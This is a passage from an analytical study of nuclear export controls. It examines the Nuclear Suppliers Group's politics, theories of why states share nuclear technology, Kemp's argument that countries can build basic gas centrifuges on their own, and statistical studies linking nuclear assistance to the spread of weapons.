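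There has been no progress on membership since. The United States restated its support in 2021 and 2023. In June 2026, during a visit by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. This was easy for Slovakia to say, because it was not the country blocking India's admission. The 48 members listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* include neither applicant, and both were still outside the NPT at the end of 2025. No state has joined the group since 2013.

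### Why governments supply

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that a supplier's strategic position mattered most in explaining why it provided sensitive nuclear assistance. He defined such assistance as significant quantities of weapons-usable material, help with weapon design, or the construction of enrichment or reprocessing plants. His new dataset did not support economic explanations.

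He argues that states able to send their armies into a region lose a good deal when a country there gets the bomb, because that country becomes harder to invade or threaten. States without that reach lose much less, and may even gain if the new weapons tie down an enemy. He therefore expects a government to be more willing to provide nuclear help when it is weak relative to the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when it does not depend on a superpower that could punish it.

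France and Israel fit this pattern well, since both regarded Egypt as an enemy and the Suez crisis had shown how little France could do in the region alone. China and Pakistan also fit, since China had fought India in 1962 and could not easily project force into South Asia, and a Pakistani bomb would keep part of India's attention on its western border. As its military reach grew, China became more careful about what it supplied.

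The Soviet Union's help to China fits Kroenig's argument badly. The Soviet army could operate on China's borders, so Moscow had much to lose from a Chinese bomb. Kroenig treats the help as a grudging attempt to hold an alliance together, particularly after Beijing complained of weak Soviet support in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. That is plausible, but Moscow had promised the sample bomb a year before the crisis. There are also very few cases of sensitive assistance, so how he classifies one or two can matter a lot.

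His definition leaves out reactors and dual-use goods, which make up most of the trade that the supplier groups control. It therefore excludes the Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 test and North Korea's reactor for Syria. Money could still explain sales of fuel, reactors or machine tools, even if it rarely explains why a government would hand over a weapon design. West Germany's 1975 deal with Brazil and France's sales in the same decade look at least partly commercial. North Korea badly needed foreign currency, and it shared no enemy with Syria that would justify the risk, except perhaps the United States.

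The motives are hard to separate in the case of China's reactors in Pakistan. China lent Pakistan most of the money for the Karachi reactors, which suggests it wanted more than a quick profit. But Pakistan was for years the only foreign buyer of Chinese power reactors, and Chinese industry wanted a working example to show other customers.

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) examines the whole market rather than individual suppliers. When many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, a buyer can play them off against each other to get technology on easier terms. Gheorghe argues that the great powers want to prevent this and are most able to when one of them dominates. They do worse when several are of similar strength, and worse still when the rivalry among them is intense. In her account, nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because the great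 powers got the other suppliers to accept common limits.

In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller argue that rivalry sometimes leads great powers to share nuclear technology rather than withhold it. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each led a bloc and wanted to attract and keep followers. Civil nuclear technology was prestigious, so once one side offered research reactors and training, the other had reason to match it.

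A simple version of either theory has trouble explaining the founding of the NSG, since Washington and Moscow were still rivals when they helped to set it up. Gheorghe's theory can account for this because the 1970s were a period of reduced tension. The Indian exemption is harder for her theory to explain. It predicts that a dominant state is best able to limit transfers, but in 2008 the United States, by far the strongest power, used its influence to loosen the main rule for a country it wanted on its side. Colgan and Miller's theory fits this case better, with China as the rival.

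Governments made these decisions for different reasons. Kroenig's account best explains the rare transfers that take a country directly towards a bomb. Commerce and competition for allies better explain sales of reactors and fuel, which are far more common. A supplier group is therefore weakest where a member both wants the sale and values the customer as an ally. China has been in that position with Pakistan for more than thirty years.

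### Whether rivalry since 2022 has stopped the NSG from changing its rules

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two NSG members at war with each other. Western governments then based their sanctions on Russia partly on the control lists of the NSG and the other export control groups, which gave Russia a reason to resist adding items to those lists.

The NSG could not agree on a public statement at its plenary that June. But Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, the SIPRI survey for the year, records two small changes to the dual-use list, which aligned the entry for certain metal-forming machines and the dimensions of centrifuge rotors with each other. In 2023 the members again failed to agree on a statement, but changed more of the text. They limited the controls on heavy water and graphite to goods meant for reactors and added three newer processes for producing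 or upgrading heavy water, as Brockmann and Héau report.

Tropepi told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that the NSG had adopted list changes after each of its plenaries from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 change to the turboexpander entry also extended it to machines that handle helium, according to NSG slides. The IAEA published the three years of changes together on 21 April 2026.

These changes are modest. The plenary adopted 28 amendments to the control lists in 2013, but it was finishing a special review that year, and an ordinary year would have fewer whatever the politics. Governments were also slow to adopt changes in national law for reasons unrelated to the war. The United States did not add the changes agreed in 2019 to its regulations until August 2023, when it also added those from 2022 (WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023)).

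The way the NSG drafts its lists probably helps. According to the Vienna Center's brief on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a Technical Experts Group of scientists and practitioners writes entries for new equipment and discusses dropping items that have become too common to control. Diplomats see a proposal only after these specialists have worked on it. Russia also has no interest in new competitors with centrifuges, because it exports reactors and enriched uranium.

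Consensus has broken down more seriously in other forums. In 2025 Russia vetoed the addition of several items to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, and a growing number of governments adopted the controls separately (SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*). The NPT Review Conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row, even though negotiators had removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance from the draft (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)).

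So rivalry has not stopped the NSG from updating its lists. The effect of rivalry on larger changes is harder to judge, because the group was already struggling to agree on those. The dispute over Indian membership, the argument over China's reactors and the failure to make the Additional Protocol a general condition of supply all date from before 2022, though the war has made agreement on any of them less likely.

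China has criticised export control groups at the United Nations for placing undue restrictions on developing countries, but it remains a member of the NSG. The General Assembly adopted a third resolution on the subject in 2024, which SIPRI takes as a sign of many states' discontent. Some researchers and former officials, mostly American, have proposed a new control group without Russia. Replacing the NSG with such a group would be a poor choice for nuclear goods, because Russia is the world's leading exporter of reactors. Outside the NSG, it would have no supplier commitments to its former partners, as China had none when it helped Pakistan in the 1980s.

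## Engineering evidence on home-built gas centrifuges

Even if every supplier followed the rules, export controls could not stop a country from building its own centrifuges out of uncontrolled materials. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former science adviser at the US State Department, argues that nearly any country can now build them this way. If he is right, controls on centrifuge exports can slow a weapons programme but cannot be relied on to prevent one.

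### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. Each pass through a porous barrier enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the step many times, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains. This takes a long chain of pumps and barriers and a great deal of electricity. A centrifuge enriches the uranium much more at each step.

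In a 2014 article, Kemp compared the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the figures.

| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | Nearly three times what Detroit used | One diesel generator |
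| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |

Kemp thought such a centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The Oak Ridge plant cost about $500 million in 1940s money.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because the Oak Ridge plant could do far more enrichment. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company with a commercial interest in centrifuges, says they use 95% less electricity at the same capacity. The rest of the difference comes mostly from the sizes of the plants. A company or government that wants only a little enriched uranium can build a small centrifuge plant, because it can add centrifuges a few at a time.

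Diffusion was therefore easier to control. A government needed large numbers of specialised barriers and compressors, and Iraq gave up on the method partly because its engineers could not copy the compressors. Diffusion plants were also easier to find. In a discussion with readers of his post *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein recalled that the CIA once found one using a magazine photograph of a Soviet electrical station. Its analysts spent months matching the equipment in the picture to known users of power, and found that a lot of electricity was going somewhere they could not account for.

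Plutonium production releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that American intelligence used to estimate Soviet output. Mike Lehman, one of Wellerstein's readers, pointed out that uranium enrichment has no equivalent marker detectable at long range.

Even so, outsiders sometimes missed diffusion plants. In December 1959 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote that China would not have the technology for many years. China was already building its plant at Lanzhou, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Argentina later kept its diffusion plant secret for five years.

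Wood and colleagues noted that by 2008 only two diffusion plants were still running, in the United States and France. Both had closed by 2013.

### How the United States gave up the centrifuge and got it back

American scientists tried centrifuges first. Wellerstein writes that in 1941 the government gave Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia nearly four times as much money for centrifuges as it gave diffusion research. But Beams's machines kept breaking down after short runs, and the Army dropped the method in January 1944 (Nuclear Museum).

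Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, describes the technology as still immature when the Americans abandoned it. In a later history, which Wellerstein summarises, he argues that the tools of the day were good enough and that the problem was Beams's undeveloped design.

The improvements came from captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, among them Gernot Zippe. Progress was slow at first. A returned prisoner who had worked there told the CIA that one colleague did not expect the method to ever work on an industrial scale. By the mid-1950s the group had a reliable machine that was simpler than the American and West German ones. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, briefed the AEC the following year, and repeated his work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The Virginia project was unclassified, and anyone could read its progress reports.

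The best-funded weapons project in the world failed to build a usable centrifuge, which is some evidence against the idea that centrifuges are simple. But the Americans had lacked a good design, and Zippe's reports made one public. Unlike Beams's sponsors, later programmes also knew from the start that the method worked.

### Fifteen people at Union Carbide

Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, studied how Zippe's centrifuge might affect the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 1960 it concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant with enough output for a few weapons. It estimated that the plant would need about four megawatts of electricity, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. The plant would fit in a modest building that outsiders would struggle to detect, especially in an industrial country.

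The analysts also found a large gap in the evidence. As far as they knew, nobody had yet run even two centrifuges connected together, but a plant needs a cascade, which is a large group of linked machines that pass the gas from one to the next.

The AEC paid Union Carbide to find out whether a cascade would work. According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive summarises, a team of at most 15 people mastered the centrifuge within 15 months. They learned to make every component themselves, and built and ran a cascade at 80% efficiency.

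This is very good evidence that a small group can solve the main technical problems, but weaker evidence about what a country without a nuclear industry could do. The team could build on Zippe's results, and its employer already ran an enrichment complex and could buy from American industry. The team was also testing the technology and did not have to produce material for a bomb.

Union Carbide's analysts issued two sets of estimates inside the government, one before this work and one after it. They put countries into three classes and estimated how long each would need to start making uranium for weapons.

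| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American know-how | 1964 estimate, with some American know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with help from an advanced country | Could not do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

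The 1964 time estimates for countries working alone were longer than those of 1960, even though Union Carbide had built a working cascade in the meantime. The reasons are unclear because censors removed much of the 1964 study before its release. The analysts may have lengthened their estimates after learning how much work the cascade took.

By these figures, keeping American know-how secret would delay an advanced country by about three years and a moderately advanced one by about two. For a country with little industry, it would help determine whether the effort succeeded or failed. The 1964 study put Pakistan in that last group. Pakistan later had stolen designs and imported equipment, and took roughly as long as the analysts had predicted.

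Other officials were more worried. Algie Wells, who ran the AEC's international division, thought in 1960 that 20 to 30 more countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. AEC staff judged the centrifuge slightly more attractive than a reactor to a government that wanted a bomb, because a reactor needed more labour, more uranium and more specialised equipment, and was difficult to hide.

### An attempt at secrecy

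The United States had already tried once to withhold the centrifuge. In 1954, Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity machines from a company in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. The occupation authorities refused, but Brazil got the machines a few years later. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department expert considered them "slightly obsolete" by 1960 and saw little danger in them.

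That year the Americans asked the British, Dutch and West German governments to classify their centrifuge research. The four reached an informal agreement during 1960 and 1961, but few participants thought it would be enough. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for a country to build centrifuges that, though inefficient, could make uranium for weapons. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted that anybody could put the secret back under control, but thought it "worth trying". Leaks about the talks led to a front-page story in *The New York Times*, which made the centrifuge better known around the world.

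The agreement could not protect the basic centrifuge design, which was already in Zippe's reports, but it protected the better designs that Urenco's partners developed later until A.Q. Khan copied them.

### Kemp's survey of twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that the basic centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, is still good enough to make uranium for weapons, while ordinary industry in most countries has improved a great deal since then. Such a centrifuge would lose money in the commercial market, but a government that wants a few bombs does not have to compete there.

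He then tested the idea against history. According to an MIT News *3 Questions* interview with him, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and the machine's technical requirements, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. For each programme, the important questions were whether it had relied on foreign help and whether today's controls would have stopped it. The second question requires more judgement, because a programme that took foreign help might have managed without it.

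Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the summary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and he thought many or most developing countries could now match those resources (Nextgov's *Expert*).

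He concluded from this that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He added that a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. If a country can build the plant alone and hide it, neither export controls nor inspections can guarantee that the country will not get a bomb.

Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, the barrier that the suppliers' system was meant to protect had already gone by the time they completed it in 1992.

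He would still keep export controls. They make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or pursue other routes to a weapon, and they force a government to spend time solving problems an experienced supplier could have solved for it. But he thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons countries want nuclear weapons. That means reducing the threat when a country fears an enemy. For countries that seek status, he suggests strengthening the stigma against nuclear weapons, as governments have done with chemical and biological ones.

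Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and neither built a bomb, which supports this part of Kemp's case. He thinks most countries in their position value their economic and security ties more than an arsenal they do not urgently need.

A programme could count as developed "without outside help" even if its engineers worked from published foreign research, since much of the basic information was public. That is fair for Kemp's purpose, because export controls can't recall a published report, but it doesn't mean these countries reinvented the centrifuge from scratch. Programme directors also have an obvious reason to play down any help they received.

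### Skill that drawings do not carry

Sociologists of science use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A skilled machinist, for example, may notice from a sound or a vibration that something is wrong without being able to explain how. If centrifuge work depends heavily on such skills, a country cannot learn them from documents alone, and restricting access to experienced people may matter more than restricting access to documents.

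Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about weapon design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with American designers. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb, and Britain had sent scientists to work on it, yet both took longer than the Americans to build their first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped practising and training successors, the world might partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

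Alexander Montgomery applied the idea to Khan's network in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005). He argued that customers who received designs and parts still lacked the hands-on skill to use them, and that policymakers were therefore wrong to treat the spread of weapons as inevitable.

Both works came out well before Kemp's 2014 article, so neither is a direct answer to it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about bombs, not centrifuges. But some centrifuge programmes fit their argument. The Americans brought Zippe to Virginia to repeat his work in person, and Iraq made little progress until German specialists arrived.

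Kemp's evidence shows that engineers can also acquire such skills on their own. Union Carbide's team learned to make all the components in little more than a year, and by his count 13 countries succeeded without outside help. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore better understood as a source of delay, whose length depends on how good a country's engineers already are and how well they are managed. Kemp accepts that management matters. He told MIT News that a government must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not.

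### From one machine to a working plant

A laboratory with a good centrifuge can still be years from producing weapons uranium. Union Carbide's analysts said that linking many machines together would be an important part of the time a programme needed, and Libya never finished that step. A plant also needs a steady supply of uranium gas, replacements for failed machines, and people who can keep everything running for months.

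The American company USEC's difficulties with a commercial centrifuge plant are a poor test of Kemp's claim. In 2012 USEC was trying to build a plant in Piketon, Ohio, with more than 11,000 centrifuges in 96 cascades, and had run into serious technical and financial trouble, even though the United States is rich and has long experience. However, USEC was using a very advanced machine and had to sell its product at a competitive price, and a small military plant would not need to do either.

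Cost estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Kemp's $20 million is for a small plant based on a known design. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more, whether a country works alone or uses stolen information. Acton's figure is more useful for a government starting from nothing because it includes the development work. That amount would strain a poor country's budget, but many governments spend more on a few fighter aircraft.

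### Whether the independent programmes were typical

Most of the countries that succeeded alone were not the ones that most worried the suppliers. Italy and Sweden had strong engineering industries and could work without a foreign government trying to stop them. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all sought centrifuge technology abroad. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on these programmes, attributes this to necessity, describing Pakistan, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges by themselves. Acton adds that Brazil and India may also have used technology taken from Urenco.

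A country that bought centrifuge technology abroad may still have been able to build its own machines. A government in a hurry will take a tested design if somebody offers one. Cases where foreign help was missing or inadequate are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Iraq's year of working alone was too short to be conclusive, Libya failed even with help, and Iran succeeded only slowly.

These cases do not refute Kemp, because he allows for badly managed programmes. He does, however, call the governments that could not run a centrifuge programme a "small subset" of future cases. If isolated and badly run governments are also the ones most likely to want a bomb, controls may work best on the countries that suppliers care about. But the older cases are less relevant today, because Pakistan's industry in 1975 was far weaker than that of most developing countries now.

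His survey is therefore convincing evidence that a competent government with time and ordinary industry could build a basic centrifuge plant. There is much less evidence that "nearly all" states could, because no country with a weak industrial base is publicly known to have built one for weapons without any outside help.

The distinction matters because a programme that needs ten years gives diplomats more chances than one that needs two. Jenkins used Kemp's argument in 2014 to ask whether Western governments needed to insist on a large cut in Iran's centrifuges. The nuclear deal reached the following year cut the number and also let inspectors monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. Export controls could not reach those workshops, so outside monitoring required Iran's consent.

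### Lasers and computer-controlled manufacturing since 2014

No additional country is publicly known to have built a secret centrifuge plant since Kemp's article appeared. This fits his view that few governments want one, but it also fits the view that controls and inspections still deter those that do.

Laser enrichment, which uses precisely tuned light to act on one uranium isotope and not the other, could eventually make secret enrichment plants easier to hide. General Electric bought the rights to an Australian process called SILEX in 2006 and said that a plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton points out that the same qualities could make a secret plant harder to find, and he worries that commercial success would encourage other countries to try laser enrichment.

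The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX plant in September 2012 without weighing these risks. It considered them the responsibility of the rest of the government, which did not address them. The company's assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

General Electric and its partner never built the plant. A successor company, Global Laser Enrichment, completed large-scale tests in 2025 and applied for a licence to build a plant in Kentucky, but no commercial laser plant was operating anywhere at the end of that year. An earlier American laser programme had ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. For now, a government looking for the easiest route to a bomb would have little reason to prefer lasers to centrifuges, and suppliers still have a good chance of keeping the most advanced laser technology to themselves.

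Computer-aided manufacturing bears more directly on Kemp's argument. Engineers can design a part on a computer, check it in simulation and send the instructions to a machine tool, which repeats the same cuts accurately. This transfers some of the machinist's skill into software, which weakens the tacit knowledge argument for making parts. It helps much less with assembling the machines, diagnosing failures and running a cascade.

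Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) that 3D printing, which builds objects in layers from a digital file, could help countries produce sensitive parts at home and make their efforts harder to detect. No government is publicly known to have built a centrifuge plant this way. The most capable 3D printers come from a limited number of manufacturers, and the NSG's dual-use list already covers many precision machine tools. Suppliers can still refuse to sell this equipment, but they have much less control over the ordinary workshop equipment that Kemp considers sufficient for a basic centrifuge.

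## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and the spread of weapons

Kemp asked whether a country could build centrifuges without foreign help. Political scientists have used statistics to ask more broadly whether countries that received nuclear help went on to get weapons more often than countries that did not. Their data cover most of the world since 1945, so they include governments that histories of weapons programmes leave out. But only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and no statistical method can make up for so few cases.

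### One row for each country in each year

The researcher begins with a table that has one row for each country in each year. The row for Pakistan in 1976, for example, would show the country's income per head and whether it had a long-standing rival, had a nuclear-armed ally, and had received nuclear help by then. The final column, the outcome, is 0 until the country acquires nuclear weapons and 1 in the year it does, after which the country has no more rows.

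The researcher then fits a model that estimates how each characteristic changes the chance of a 1. A common choice is the Cox hazard model. The "hazard" is the chance that a country acquires weapons in a given year if it has not already done so, and the model takes this form:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as whether it received help, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. A characteristic makes no difference to the hazard if its b is 0 and doubles the hazard if its b is 0.69.

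The results are therefore multipliers, and they are easy to misread because the baseline is so low. Nine acquisitions in about 5,900 rows is a chance of roughly 0.15% a year for each country. Eight times that is still only about 1% a year.

Some studies instead use the start of a weapons programme as the outcome. That gives them a few more cases, but the dates are less reliable because governments hide the decision to start one.

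### Wanting weapons and being able to make them

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons*, set out three motives. A government may want weapons for security against a threatening neighbour. Domestic groups, especially nuclear scientists and officials, may push for them because a weapons programme brings money and influence. International norms also matter, since nuclear weapons can bring a government prestige or disgrace. Sagan thought each motive mattered in some cases and that none dominated.

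Researchers call these demand-side explanations and have proposed others. Etel Solingen argues that governments whose supporters depend on foreign trade avoid nuclear weapons because the reaction abroad would do them too much harm. Jacques Hymans focuses on how individual leaders understand their nation's identity. If such explanations account for most of what happened, export controls address the less important part of the problem.

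Supply-side explanations start from what a country can make. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) tested both supply-side and demand-side explanations statistically. Jo and Gartzke scored countries on seven capacities, including uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers and electricity production. Both studies found that countries with greater industrial capacity or a threatening neighbourhood were more likely to have or acquire nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) pointed out that neither pair of researchers had considered help from abroad, and set out to measure it.

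### Kroenig's estimate for sensitive assistance

Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive nuclear assistance. Kroenig defined such assistance as in his study of why governments supply it. He counted a country as a recipient from the first year it received any, and required two sources for each case.

He expected such help to matter because it gives engineers a working design and access to people who have run the equipment. It can also save money, and it shortens the time other governments have to intervene. By the time American intelligence understood how far Israel had got with French help, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

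Kroenig ran several comparisons. The multipliers below come from his estimates, and the ranges from the standard errors he reports with them.

| Comparison | Effect of assistance on the yearly chance of acquiring weapons | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No other characteristics considered | 28 times | 4 to 180 times |
| Allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, allies, type of government and trade | 8 times | 2 to 28 times |
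| The same, among 18 countries with weapons programmes | 4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 13 times | 2 to 96 times |

He presents the second and third results as increases of 711% and 338%. The estimate falls sharply once the model accounts for differences between countries, so much of the raw association came from recipients being more industrialised or having more enemies. The comparison among countries with weapons programmes is the most useful for judging export controls, because those governments had all taken steps towards a bomb. Its estimate is the smallest of the four, and the range runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

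Kroenig's figures do not fully support his conclusion that scholars should pay less attention to which states want nuclear weapons and more to which can produce them. In the main model, having a long-standing rival multiplied the chance of acquiring weapons by about 11, more than assistance did, and having a nuclear-armed ally reduced it by more than 80%. These two estimates are less precise than the one for assistance, but that doesn't make the effects smaller. The largest multiplier, about 31, was for industrial capacity, which supplier groups can do little about. Kroenig defined industrial capacity as making steel and being able to generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

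He also tested how much the finding depended on China, Israel and Pakistan by removing them from the data. The finding did not change when he removed any one of them, but removing any two left only one assisted country with a bomb, so the effect of assistance was no longer statistically significant.

### Recoding one of the nine

Counting by country instead of by year is simpler and makes the dependence on single cases easier to see. Kroenig lists twelve recipients of sensitive assistance. Besides the three that acquired weapons by 2000, they are Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. His main models cover 156 countries, which leaves 144 that received none.

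South Africa is one of those 144, although historians dispute how much its enrichment process drew on West German work. If a researcher counted South Africa as assisted, the share of acquirers that had help would rise from three in nine to four in nine.

Pakistan could move the other way, from assisted to unassisted. Kroenig counts French help with reprocessing and Chinese help with enrichment and weapon design. A very strict researcher might count neither, because France abandoned the reprocessing plant before it was complete and China denies helping Pakistan to build weapons. But the evidence for Chinese help is better than the evidence against it.

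| Coding | Acquirers that had help | Recipients that acquired weapons | Other countries that acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig's | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 144 (4.2%) |
| South Africa counted as assisted | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 5 of 143 (3.5%) |
| Pakistan counted as unassisted | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 145 (4.8%) |

Changing how one country is coded moves the share by 11 percentage points. On Kroenig's coding, recipients acquired weapons about six times as often as other countries. The ratio rises to nine if South Africa is recoded and falls to just under four if Pakistan is recoded. In this simple count, changing any single case does not reverse the association, but its size is very uncertain.

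North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, too late to be included in the data. Adding it as a recipient of help would bring the share of nuclear acquirers that had help to four in ten, which favours Kroenig's argument. But it would count as a recipient only if Khan's sales were Pakistani state policy. Kroenig says they were, by any reasonable definition, whereas Albright and Rietz think Khan went beyond what his government had approved.

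### Ordinary civil help

Most nuclear trade involves reactors, fuel and training, which fall outside Kroenig's definition. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied this wider trade using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. He found that this applied even to apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

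His explanation, developed in his doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), is that civil nuclear assistance leaves a country with trained people and a nuclear bureaucracy. Weapons then look more feasible, and some officials have an interest in exploring them. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found in 2014 that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA related to the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. If these findings are right, the exchange of technology that Article IV of the NPT promises has helped to spread nuclear weapons.

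By contrast, Kroenig found that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, though the result was statistically significant in only some versions of his model. He suggested that the treaty's bargain might be working, with governments giving up the option of a bomb in return for civil technology.

Nicholas Miller addressed this disagreement in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them after 1954, only five had an energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars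 doubt that it ever meant to build a bomb.

Miller then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. It was 0.17% for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25% for countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51% with an energy programme and 0.20% without. These percentages rest on only 15 starts, just one of which was in a country with a working reactor.

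He also ran nine regression models with different measures of energy programmes and different controls. The estimated effect was negative in seven and statistically significant in none. In the version most favourable to the traditional fear, after allowing for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that with so few cases his tests could easily miss a real effect. His results are good evidence against a large effect of power programmes, but don't rule out a modest one.

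The conflict with Fuhrmann comes partly from what each study counted. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A government that wants the option of a bomb may sign many such agreements and build little, while one that builds power stations may have different aims from the start.

Miller's own explanation gives suppliers a larger role. An energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. It also gives a government more to lose from sanctions if it breaks its promises, because most programmes depend on imports. When he wrote, 11 of the 12 countries making fuel for the most common type of reactor were NSG members, as were all five of the main reactor-exporting countries.

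In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country's chances of a weapons capability by the 1990s depended critically on buying a reactor abroad. By then Iraq had secretly begun enrichment work, which did not need a reactor.

### Whether the NSG changed what suppliers sold

All of these studies examine the buyers. To test the NSG itself, a researcher would have to examine whether its rules changed what suppliers sold or to whom.

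Most of Fuhrmann's thesis is about why suppliers sell. He found that governments were more likely to sign nuclear agreements with their allies and with countries that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to sign with countries they had fought. He later added, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, that democracies tended to favour other democracies. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to.

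He also examined ten agreements that his model had failed to predict. These suggested that new suppliers might behave differently from established ones, but further tests gave this no significant support. The result is mildly reassuring for supplier groups, which worry that newcomers will undercut them, although the established suppliers' own record was not strong.

Fuhrmann concluded that the non-proliferation regime, and the NPT in particular, had little effect on civil nuclear cooperation. This is a weak test of the NSG for two reasons. The data run from 1950 to 2000, and the NSG required full-scope safeguards for only the last nine of those 51 years. The NSG's members also aimed to attach conditions to agreements, not to reduce their number, and a count of agreements does not distinguish sales under full-scope safeguards from sales without them.

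Kroenig's list of sensitive assistance covers a more relevant kind of sale, though the check it allows is rougher. Eight countries first received such assistance between 1958 and 1980. Their first suppliers were the Soviet Union, France, Italy and West Germany, all of which were in the NSG by the time it published its guidelines in 1978. Four more countries first received it between 1981 and 2000, from China and Pakistan, which were both outside the group.

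| Period | New recipients | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 to 1974 | China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan | Soviet Union, France; later China, to Pakistan |
| 1975 to 1980 | Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt | France, Italy, West Germany |
| 1981 to 2000 | Iran, Algeria, Libya, North Korea | China, Pakistan |

By this count, no NSG member gave sensitive assistance to a new customer after 1980. The members' promise of restraint may have had some effect, but the change came during the long period when the group was not meeting, so regular meetings and the 1992 rules cannot explain it. American pressure on individual sellers was also strong in those years, and several large contracts had already caused public disputes. Twelve recipients are too few to separate these causes. The list suggests that the remaining risk lay with sellers outside the group, to whom governments that wanted sensitive technology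 could still turn.

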